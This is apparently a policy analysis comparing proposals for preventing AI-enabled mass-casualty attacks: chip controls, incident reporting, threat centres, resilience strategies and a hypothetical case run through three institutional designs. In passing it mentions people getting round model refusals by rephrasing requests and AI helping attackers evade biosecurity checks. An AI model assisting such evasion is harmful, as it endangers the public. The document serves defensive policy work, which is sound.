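The plan for chips is the most detailed. A seller would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and even trusted firms would have to report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also use signal delays to estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if someone had moved it to the wrong country.

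Hendrycks and colleagues support this focus on chips by citing a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that a leading model needs a great deal of computing, but much weaker evidence about terrorists, who don't need the best model and may not need to train one at all. Running a published model takes far fewer chips than training one.

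### Incident reports and a threat centre

Other proposals concentrate on getting warnings to the right people. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a compulsory reporting system for the gravest threats only. It would work in stages:

1. Before releasing a leading model, a company writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat.
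2. The company treats as an incident "any event which weakens a claim" in that document.
3. It notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency coordinates an emergency response if one is necessary.
4. The agency can investigate the cause, with access to the model, and can order all the companies concerned to improve their safeguards.

Suppose a company claims that its model can't meaningfully help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, then finds the model coaching someone through an attack on a substation. Under Ortega's proposal, the company would have to report the discovery because it shows the claim is false. Ortega took the approach from nuclear power, aviation and biological research, where operators also report near misses. In 2024, for example, the operator of an American nuclear plant told the regulator that a secondary containment structure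 had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was coming.

This definition has the advantage that companies do much of the sorting before anything goes wrong. It also rewards them for making as few claims as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and would counter it by having the agency review each document. A larger gap is that the system covers only failures of models. If a model refuses to help a man grow anthrax, the claim that it can't help him still holds, so the company may have nothing to report about him. Ortega also leaves open how actively companies should search their logs and how the rules would apply to models with public weights.

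In *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) the central point for information on AI risks. ODNI would gather classified intelligence, and CAISI would collect companies' reports and the results of outside tests. ODNI would then send agencies and companies warnings in versions they were allowed to read. If an incident passed a set level of severity, an emergency council could call in outside experts who already had security clearances.

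Rosen and Covino also want Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year. That is about what BioWatch used to cost and roughly a fifth of the CWMD Office's budget. Both programmes performed poorly despite their funding, so CAISI would also need a way to show that its tests find real dangers. The memo puts an intelligence office at the centre of its proposal but sets no limits on what that office could do with information about individual users.

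Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that arrangements for common threats may not be enough for rare ones. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so companies and agencies have learned to exchange warnings about them. Biological attacks are so rare that no comparable channel exists. Yet by 2025 an AI model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on one test of knowledge, though Hersman acknowledges that the test didn't measure the ability to make a weapon. The AI Threat Fusion Center she proposes would start with biology.

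The centre would handle classified and company information every day, assess threats and run secret tests of AI models. Companies would have a regular channel for reporting malicious behaviour. Staff would also issue warnings in a crisis and judge whether particular scientific data was safe to publish. The workforce would include a permanent core, people on rotation from companies and agencies, and reservists. Companies would cover part of the cost by lending staff and other resources, perhaps in return for protection from lawsuits and export-control penalties. They would also help govern the centre, which might build trust but would give them influence over a body that handles information about their models' weaknesses.

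Hersman would keep the centre out of law enforcement and foreign spying, and bar the use of its data to punish companies. Companies would send it suspicious patterns and high-risk prompts, but no logs that identify users. The centre could warn every AI company about a new trick for extracting advice on toxins, but it couldn't discover that the person behind the trick had also ordered suspicious DNA, because it wouldn't know who that person was.

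She models her proposal on the National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence from many agencies under legal rules that protect Americans' data. The center had a file on the Christmas 2009 bomber, but he was still able to board the plane. Pooling information is of little use if nobody who receives it has a duty to act on it or pass it on.

### Resilience and the limits of denial

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner replies to Hendrycks and colleagues that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A government can therefore watch the leading companies by following the largest computing clusters, but to stop terrorists from ever having a model that can teach a novice to make smallpox, it has to control more computers every year.

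Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would similarly become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner proposes instead using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability. Governments could spend that time on DNA screening, disease monitoring, vaccines, protective equipment and help for vulnerable infrastructure. She supports temporarily delaying the spread of an ability if that gives more time for this work. She warns that very fast progress in AI could make the buffer too short to avoid a catastrophe.

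Estimates of the buffer vary. Toner says that an ability often moves from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop in a couple of years. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American leaders. Governments have rarely set up international controls that quickly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first guidelines four years after India's nuclear test, and Zelikow and colleagues point out that the first American–Soviet nuclear agreement took 18 years. These delays are a reason not to rely on a new denial regime, but they also raise doubts about whether governments could improve public health and computer security fast enough.

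The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different objection, that an AI model often can't determine what a request is for. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they give the example of a persuasive email, which could be advertising or an attempt to steal a password. They would put the main defences where the harm happens. Email filters and secure browsers can stop password theft, and checks on purchases can stop someone from obtaining ingredients for a biological weapon. They also argue that restricting AI would deprive defenders of tools for finding weaknesses in their systems.

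This objection is convincing for fraud, where each step looks innocent, but less so for nuclear weapons, where Anthropic's filter did well in early tests. In biology, specialists would have to say which requests are suspicious enough to matter.

A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes three signs that a government measure is extraordinary. It restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal rulemaking. Lutnick's letter seems to show all three. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, though, and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

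They also admit that governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires legislators to fund it and many agencies to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. This is a problem for their proposal, because a defence that relies on dozens of institutions can fail at any of them. They reply that denial depends on a single barrier, which a cheaper way of training models could defeat.

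*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. By that definition, a specialist office that helped DNA companies recognise dangerous orders would itself be a form of adaptation.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives everyone from individuals to national governments a role in resilience. People could keep some money where an AI agent can't reach it. Data centres could learn to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without disconnecting the others. Jackson also suggests a public reporting scheme modelled on "See Something, Say Something", an American campaign that asks the public for tips about terrorism, although he notes that those tips had limited accuracy and value.

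Jackson is mainly concerned with AI accidents and misuse that fall short of a national catastrophe but are frequent enough that they could do great harm in total. His paper is therefore a strong argument for investing in the everyday-crime track and in ordinary safety, but it doesn't settle who should look for a would-be mass killer.

Some people who plan for the worst cases also support layered defence. In a podcast from RAND (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes a strategy against pandemics at least ten times as bad as COVID-19, which combines nine measures because an attacker might get around any one of them. Guerra also warns that AI could help attackers evade the checks on biological materials, so the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour may need strengthening as AI improves.

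The table separates views on denying access from views on special institutions.

| Source | Deny access to dangerous models? | Special institution or powers? |
|---|---|---|
| Zelikow and colleagues | Partly, and expect only a delay | Yes, for threat assessment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Mainly stronger export controls |
| Ortega | Not the main aim | Yes, for incidents |
| Rosen and Covino | Protect weights from theft | Yes, a hub at ODNI |
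| Hersman | Not the main aim | Yes, a new centre |
| Toner | Only for a limited time | No clear position |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No, apart from short-term limits | Prefer to strengthen existing defences |
| Bernardi and colleagues | As one method among others | No clear position |
| Jackson | Not the main aim | Spread the work widely |

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to rejecting a dedicated track, since they would rely mainly on existing institutions and distrust exceptional powers. But they also want experts to test whether AI could help someone make dangerous compounds, and a small specialist office could organise such tests. The proposals differ much less on specialist staff than on who may use a model.

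### How far the weapons analogy goes

Nuclear controls work, to the extent they do, because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce. AI chips are similarly scarce for a company that wants hundreds of thousands of them to train a leading model, but not for someone who wants to run a published model at home. However, someone using a model's advice to make a pathogen would still need DNA, cells and equipment, so controls on those could remain useful long after controls on the model had failed.

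Very few people have a legitimate use for plutonium, but an AI service may have hundreds of millions of legitimate users, including many who ask about viruses. Chemicals are a better comparison, because ordinary customers can still buy them under the FBI's tripwires.

AI also differs from atomic weapons in who owns the knowledge. In 1946 the US government could make atomic data secret by default, because most of it came from a wartime government programme. Companies developed today's leading AI models and control them, which is one reason Zelikow and colleagues consider past arms control a poor template. But identifying a dangerous user may require both what a government knows about weapons and what a company knows about its users. That supports regular contact between company staff and government specialists, though it doesn't require the government to own or license the models.

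The last difference matters most for the design of a track. An AI company finds romance scammers and possible weapon-makers in the same logs, whereas a uranium plant never had to look for scammers. The company's reviewers usually have to read a conversation to know which kind of case it is. A completely separate mass-casualty track would have to duplicate that monitoring or rely on the company's ordinary abuse team to send it cases.

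*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) offers some support for using the same initial screening for everyday crime and mass-casualty threats. Banks already use software that learns what normal payments look like and flags unusual ones, and email providers catch phishing in a similar way. Nouri would extend the method to DNA orders and power grids. For the rarest threats, specialists would still have to review what the software flagged.

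### One case in three designs

In an invented case, a gene-synthesis company declines an order in March from a man called Adam because the sequence matches part of a dangerous virus and he can't name a laboratory. In April, an AI company closes his account after he asks a dozen times, in different words, how to grow a virus. In May, a college where he used to study reports the theft of a centrifuge, which is ordinary laboratory equipment. A police officer talks to Adam, finds no evidence against him and files a short report. Adam may be planning an attack or may be a hobbyist whom somebody at the college dislikes.

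With separate tracks, the gene-synthesis company calls the FBI's WMD coordinator, while the AI company and the police treat their cases as everyday misuse and theft. A merged body would receive all these reports and handle everything from fraud to weapons. In the third design, everyday teams still detect cases but must refer those that match a short list of warning signs. The referrals go to a cell of perhaps a few dozen specialists and investigators, who can ask other organisations whether they have a record of the same person.

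| | Separate tracks | One merged body | Shared detection and a specialist cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | The FBI sees the DNA order, the AI company the conversations and local police the theft report | The same staff can see all three records, and those of everyone else in the system | Each organisation sees its own record, and the cell sees all three after a referral |
| Who may act | The FBI can open a case, the AI company can close the account and police can investigate the theft | The body's own investigators | The cell can ask and assess, while the FBI or police visit, search and arrest |
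| Who pays | Each company and agency pays for its own part | Mostly one public budget | Companies pay for detection, and public money covers the cell and the cost of referrals |

With separate tracks, the coordinator has one weak signal. Adam says on the phone that he was curious, and the coordinator closes the file. The AI company sees no sign of an imminent attack and has no duty to report him. The police officer has an unsolved petty theft. All three have followed their own rules, and nobody knows that their records concern the same man. The advantage is that if Adam is harmless, he has suffered little more than two awkward conversations and a closed account.

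The merged body could match the records in minutes. But the investigator who gets the match may also have 40 fraud cases with victims who are still losing money, and Adam's file has no victim. The FBI had to press its field divisions to make their WMD coordinators full-time, so the file could easily wait for weeks. After a real attack, managers might instead move fraud staff to cases like Adam's and leave them there. AI companies might also report less to a body that could prosecute their customers for anything it found. German courts would probably not allow such a body if it freely mixed intelligence with police files.

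In the third design, the abuse team sees that Adam has repeatedly asked for help with a listed virus after the model refused, which is one of the warning signs, and refers him to the cell. A virologist there reads his questions and sees whether he lacks basic knowledge or only one difficult step. The cell then asks gene-synthesis companies and the police about him, learns of the order and the theft, and passes the case to the FBI. Agents can visit him, but they still need a warrant to search his home.

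This design can fail without anyone noticing. If the specialists leave a virus off the list, the abuse team closes the account and refers nobody. If Adam used a friend's name for the DNA order, the cell won't find the order. If he ran a published model on his own computer, the case may never start unless the gene-synthesis company refers him. Legislators would also have to decide when an AI company may send the cell a name when there is no emergency. Hersman's rule against identifiable logs would prevent the match. Organisations could instead use a shared formula to convert names and birth dates into codes. The cell would then compare codes and ask for a name only after a match, although a false name would defeat this method too.

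The cell would depend heavily on a well-chosen list. If companies made 10,000 referrals a year and each took a specialist two hours to review, the work would occupy about 12 full-time people. At $250,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year. A list ten times too broad would require nearly 120 people. The government might be able to fund those positions, but it would struggle to find enough virologists to fill them. The cell would also need a rule for deleting the records of people it had cleared, or it would gradually build a file on thousands of harmless users.

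Shared detection with a specialist cell looks best for Adam's case. But the case was written with three separate signals, which favours any design that can combine them. Few of the foiled plots in *Building on Clues* depended on linked records. If Adam had told a friend what he was planning and the friend had called the police, separate tracks might have worked as well, provided the officer knew to call the FBI.

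The proposals and the comparison of designs are informed judgements, and nobody has tested them against one another. Hersman recommends exercises in which officials and company staff work through invented crises. Organisers could also use such exercises to compare designs. They could give each design the same few hundred invented files, nearly all about harmless people, and record how many plotters it found, how long it took and how many innocent people the FBI would have visited.
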